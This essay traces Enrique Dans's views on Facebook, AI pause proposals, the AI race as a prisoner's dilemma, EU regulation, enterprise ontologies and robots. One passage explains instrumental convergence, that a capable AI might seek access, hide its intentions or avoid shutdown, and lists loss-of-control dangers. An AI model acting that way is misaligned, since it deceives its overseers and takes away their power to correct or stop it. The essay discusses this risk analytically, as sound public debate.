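By 2020 he was writing in Capital that Facebook had gone from a likeable social network to a "sinister monster" that devoured privacy and could take Donald Trump to the White House. Facebook was already using personal data to target advertising when he was recommending social networks to brands, and he later condemned the collection of the same data that had helped companies know their customers. Facebook had grown in the meantime, though, and he had more evidence by then.

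Although Dans came to view Facebook more harshly, he did not oppose young people's use of technology. Berciano Jiménez took from the 2019 book the lesson that adults keep making the mistake of limiting what young people may use instead of teaching them how to use it. Dans gave that advice six years before Australia began keeping under-16s off the main platforms in December 2025, but it is hard to reconcile with a legal age limit of that kind. It is also harder to defend if Facebook is as predatory as he says, because a child then loses less by staying off it. One way to hold both views is to restrict what the companies may do and let children join.

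## What does he say about artificial intelligence and its regulation?

Dans has become more critical of artificial intelligence, much as he did of Facebook. In 2023 he objected to the alarm about AI, but by 2026 he was asking for binding limits on the companies that build it.

Dans wrote a chapter for UNESCO, "AI: Myths and Realities", in 2017, the same year Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's chatbots. The chapter is therefore a poor guide to his views on ChatGPT. He also sits on UNESCO's Netexplo advisory board, according to CEPA. His position on stopping AI dates from spring 2023.

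### The pause letter and Hinton's departure

The pause letter appeared four months after ChatGPT. The letter, reprinted in EMSNow's *Open Letter from Technologists with Plea to Pause AI Training*, describes laboratories in an "out-of-control race" to build systems that not even their creators could "understand, predict, or reliably control". Reason's *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* quotes its central request, that all laboratories stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. The signatories wanted the laboratories to spend that time on shared safety rules, and did not ask anyone to withdraw a model or give up AI research.

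On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make these systems possible, announced that he had left Google to speak freely about the dangers. He told The New York Times that he feared bad actors would misuse AI. He also said he no longer believed that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away.

Dans had answered the letter in a March post with "Terminator" and "the inevitability of the technological fact" in its title. He repeated the argument after Hinton's announcement, in *Geoffrey Hinton y los peligros de la tecnología* (2023). Nobody can "uninvent" a technology, he wrote, and anyone who sees an advantage in using one will use it, so trying to stop them is useless. He argued that society can regulate AI, as it regulates everything else, but must first understand all its possibilities and risks. He also wrote that many people were using the letter and Hinton's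 departure as a pretext to "demonise" everything based on machine learning.

He thought those people confused sophisticated automation with human thought. He argued that a generative model has no intentions, consciousness or interests and can never have any, so its only purpose is the one its user gives it. He described such a model as recombining items from an "enormous database". That is wrong, because a language model works from numerical weights set during training and has no store of texts to search unless someone connects it to one.

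The letter's signatories asked for a delay, which his point about uninventing doesn't address. His demand that understanding come before regulation is close to their reason for wanting one. Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of neural networks, explained in *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test* that he signed because people needed time to understand the systems and develop national and international rules. If regulators must wait until they understand a model, while companies keep training new ones, the rules will always be out of date.

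Dans also wrote that Hinton saw the problem as how people use the technology. That covers Hinton's fear of bad actors but leaves out his fear of machines becoming smarter than the people who build them. The two men agreed more than the post suggests on whether anyone could stop the research. Hinton had not signed the letter, and he told CNN that if Americans stopped, people in China wouldn't.

Dans's scepticism held up well as a forecast. Within days, Mollman (2023) reported in *Google CEO won't commit to pausing A.I. development* that Sundar Pichai was not ready to stop. In July, Fortune (2023) reported that BCS, the British professional body for computing, had called the pause unrealistic and said it would help bad actors. By then, Elon Musk, who had signed the letter, had founded his own AI company.

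### The race in 2026

Dans returned to the subject in June 2026, when Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, said a coordinated worldwide slowdown would be desirable. He replied with *La pausa de la inteligencia artificial es una buena idea* (2026), whose full title translates as "The AI pause is a good idea… that is never going to happen". He wrote that the obstacle had always been economic and geopolitical, and that the more a company believes AI will cure diseases and create wealth, the less reason it has to stop.

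In September Jacob Coxon, who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned and warned that both companies were racing towards a superintelligence able to improve itself. Two Anthropic researchers, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed him and estimated a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within ten years. Dans responded in at least three posts that month. The first was *El momento en que Hinton empezó a tener razón* (2026), or "The moment Hinton began to be right".

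In it he set aside films about killer robots and listed less dramatic dangers, including automated attacks on infrastructure, help with biological weapons and a gradual loss of human power. He explained the underlying worry through instrumental convergence, the idea that very different goals call for some of the same intermediate steps. Even without hatred or consciousness, a capable system might find that gaining access, hiding its intentions or avoiding shutdown helps with almost any task people give it.

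Dans recalled that in 2023, while others ridiculed Hinton, he had said that Hinton might be right but that nobody could stop the technology. That summary is generous to Dans, who did call the technology unstoppable but also complained of demonisation and wrote that models could never have intentions. This last claim is compatible with Hinton being right if "intention" means a conscious wish, since a system can pursue an assigned goal in harmful ways without one. But in that case, Dans's 2023 argument about consciousness offered little reassurance. Hinton now goes further and is convinced that AI systems already have real intentions, according to Onda Cero's *Esto no ha pasado 1x35* (2026).

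In *El dilema del prisionero que puede acabar con la humanidad* (2026), Dans explained the AI race with the prisoner's dilemma, a standard problem in game theory. Suppose two laboratories score each outcome from 1 to 4. Racing while the rival pauses scores 4, pausing together 3, racing together 2 and pausing alone 1. Racing scores one point more than pausing whatever the rival does, so each laboratory races, and both end up with 2 when they could have had 3.

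He saw the same game between countries, and called Anthropic the "perfect" demonstration. By his account, the company in February dropped its promise not to train models without sufficient safeguards, because a promise that bound only Anthropic made no sense while competitors sped up.

The scores depend on what each player thinks winning is worth. Dans cites a study by the research institute RAND which found that racing remains the stable outcome as long as the perceived benefit of being first exceeds the perceived risk. If a laboratory believed that the winner might destroy everyone, itself included, racing alone might be worth only 2. It would then prefer to pause whenever it could be sure that its rival had paused too. Good inspections could solve that much easier problem. In the prisoner's dilemma, a laboratory would cheat even if it knew the other had stopped, so an agreement would also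 need penalties. Anthropic's stated condition, a pause that includes everyone and that outsiders can verify, fits the easier game, though the company gives up nothing by stating it.

Dans did not fully accept the predictions of extinction. In *La única jugada ganadora* (2026), he asked whether the known dangers justified the current "paranoia" and answered only that they certainly justified control, regulation and liability. The title refers to the conclusion of the film *WarGames* that the only winning move is not to play. In Europa Press' *Expertos ante una posible pérdida de control de la IA* (2026), Spanish experts similarly warned against both alarmism and indifference.

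### Was it ever inevitable?

By September 2026, Dans no longer called the research "inevitable" in the sense that nobody can stop it. He described the obstacle to stopping it as a "coordination trap", not a physical impossibility. Biology offers a precedent for a short pause. In 1974 leading biologists called for a halt to certain gene-splicing experiments, and researchers held off until a conference the following year agreed on safety rules, but that was a small field with little money at stake.

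Dans pointed out that in September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was considering a pause, but only if the other laboratories slowed down too. Altman said that some of them would not accept one. Dans thought the companies all saw stopping alone as "suicide", and Altman's offer doesn't show that any of them would do it. His terms don't rule out a pause, since a government could impose one on the companies in its own country that refused. Agencia SINC's *Las grandes compañías de IA quieren echar el freno* reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had spoken in favour of slowing down, but noted that this might suit them for reasons other than safety.

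Dans's claim that no single country can stop AI on its own is more plausible. He cites the British government, which refused to require an emergency off switch for dangerous models because companies could still develop and run them abroad. The argument is weaker for the United States, where several of the leading laboratories are based.

In June he had added that AI resembles software more than nuclear reactors, since a training run is easier to hide than a missile silo. Copying a finished model is easy to hide, but training a frontier model takes huge data centres and specialised chips that only a few companies can make, and inspectors could at least look for those. Dans seems to have accepted this, because in September he asked for controls on large training runs.

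Dans said in 2023 that governments could regulate how people use AI, just as they regulate other things, and he has never claimed otherwise. He called it "completely inevitable" that machines would take over many more jobs. But in *Radiología* (August 2026), he cited Hinton's 2016 advice to stop training radiologists as a failed prediction.

### What rules does he want?

Dans wants to change AI companies' incentives because he doesn't expect their executives to develop "better feelings". In his September posts, he calls for mandatory limits tied to what a model can do, independent testing, government access to models, compulsory incident reporting and international checks on any pause. He takes the safety commitments companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit as a starting point, but wants them enforceable.

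For the international part, he suggested two models. CERN, the European physics laboratory, shows that countries can pool money and talent. The International Atomic Energy Agency relies on declarations and inspections because its members don't trust one another. Dans imagines an AI body that would test the most powerful models, control access to them and develop uses in medicine, education and climate science. Testing and development could conflict, since an agency that builds its own advanced models would be inspecting its competitors. The nuclear model also depends on traceable materials. Dans had said in June that AI lacks these, but chips might serve the same purpose.

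His opinion of the EU AI Act is much less clear. No article by Dans about the Act, its delays or Spain's own AI legislation was found, so one can only compare his demands with the law. In late 2026, the Act banned certain uses of AI, applied its first rules to general-purpose models and required that people be told when they were dealing with a machine. Its main controls on AI in hiring, credit, public benefits and migration were not yet in force. *El reglamento europeo de IA llega a su aplicación general* (De la Serna, 2026) reported that the European Commission defended the delay as a way to reduce the burden on companies while experts wrote technical standards. *La IA entra en una fase crítica en Europa* (Montañez Romero, 2026) reported that the Act takes effect in stages until 2028.

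The EU's AI Act already includes some of what Dans asks for. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents to the EU. The Act does not require them to get a licence before a large training run, and it provides no way to verify a pause in China or the United States. In Spain, the national supervisor AESIA has been able to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, according to El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026).

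He is much clearer about the companies. In 2023 he praised Google for holding back a chatbot it considered unready and criticised OpenAI for releasing ChatGPT without much thought for its errors. When Pope Leo XIV devoted his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, to AI in May 2026, Dans titled his post "The Pope, artificial intelligence and the sin of not pointing the finger". By September he was calling AI companies "irresponsible" and complaining that governments had done nothing to restrain them after earlier incidents.

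Others in Spain share the concern. Amparo Alonso, a professor at the university in his home city, said in El Español's *¿Es realmente peligrosa la inteligencia artificial?* (2026) that society could not leave these decisions to technology companies. Some suspect that AI companies want rules that would leave them as the only authorised developers, and Dans was too quick to class this suspicion under "conspiracy theories". A large company can afford licences and audits that would keep a small one out, and he recommends "aggressive" licensing.

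### When every company rents the same model

Alongside these warnings, Dans spent much of 2026 writing a series of posts for companies that want to use AI. In *Cuando todos tienen la misma inteligencia artificial* (2026), he compared the language model to a computer's processor, which is just one important but replaceable part. Companies can already save money by sending simple questions to a cheap model and difficult ones to an expensive one. In June, he had written about a company that, according to a consultant, was billed $500 million for using Claude.

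Dans argues that if competitors can all rent the same general intelligence, a company has to find its advantage in its own context, such as its documents, rules, relationships and history, and in what it learns from the results of its decisions. In *La verdadera razón por la que la inteligencia artificial empresarial está estancada* (2026), he blamed slow progress in corporate AI on an industry that builds from metaphors when it needs formal models of how a business works.

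The central claim of *La inteligencia artificial no puede optimizar lo que no entiende* (2026) is that AI cannot properly optimise what it cannot represent. Dans argues that a company should begin with an ontology, a structured description of the things it deals with, the links between them and the actions it can take. It then needs a "world model", which predicts the result of each action. Dans's example is a call centre that makes its staff keep calls short, which cuts costs but tends to drive customers away.

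Suppose, using invented figures, that the centre takes 10,000 calls a month, each from a different customer, and that a minute costs €0.50. Cutting the average call from eight minutes to six saves €10,000. If the rush makes an extra 1% of those callers leave, the company loses 100 customers. At €300 of future profit each, that costs €30,000, leaving the company €20,000 worse off.

An AI system that has only call times and wages would recommend the cut. An ontology would connect each call to a customer and a contract, which would show who left. It still wouldn't show whether short calls made them leave, because customers who have already decided to go may hang up sooner. To test this, the company could set a time limit for a random half of its staff and compare the results. A world model could use the answer the next time a manager proposed a similar saving. Dans recognises that these decisions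 need reasoning about cause and effect, which makes his argument better than the usual advice to collect more data.

The argument has two weaknesses. Building ontologies by hand is slow and expensive, as Dans admits, and a small company may never earn back the cost. A better model might also read the company's records and draft much of the ontology itself, which would make the choice of model matter more than he suggests. Dans has a stake in the idea that the value lies in applications built on top of AI models, because he has a role at TuringDream, which sells them.

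### Robots and the limits of language models

In *Robots para enseñar a la inteligencia artificial cómo funciona el mundo* (2026), Dans compared AI models to the prisoners in Plato's cave, who see only shadows on a wall. Models learn from text, images and video that someone else produced, so a model can be trained on a thousand descriptions of a hot cup without any physical experience of one.

A robot with cameras and sensors for touch, force and balance could form a guess, act on it and learn from the result. Dans favours human-shaped robots because people have built stairs, doors and tools for human bodies, and because such robots can learn from human demonstrations. He thinks the experience that millions of them could gather in factories, hospitals and homes may prove as valuable as their work. He doesn't discuss there how their recording in people's homes would affect privacy, although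 he had condemned Facebook for collecting far less intimate data.

Experiments have cast doubt on the cave comparison. Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model only on lists of moves from the board game Othello, without showing it a board or telling it the rules. They could still work out from its internal activity which pieces stood on which squares, and when they altered that internal picture, the model's choice of moves changed to match. So a model given only "shadows" can sometimes reconstruct what casts them. But a kitchen is far messier than a game with 64 squares and exact rules, so robots may still need the practice Dans describes.

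By late 2026 models could also write a program, run it, and revise it when it failed, which is the cycle of action and consequence he wants, only inside a computer. His 2023 claim that a model "simply recombines" what it finds has held up poorly. In July 2025 experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students, which was enough for a gold medal. The problems were new and required full proofs, so the models could not simply look up the answers. One can still call this recombination, but the term is no longer much of a guide to what a model can't do. In ABC Color's *Hinton, padre de la IA* (2026), Hinton predicted that people will be unable to understand some of what AI tells us, just as rats cannot understand prime numbers.
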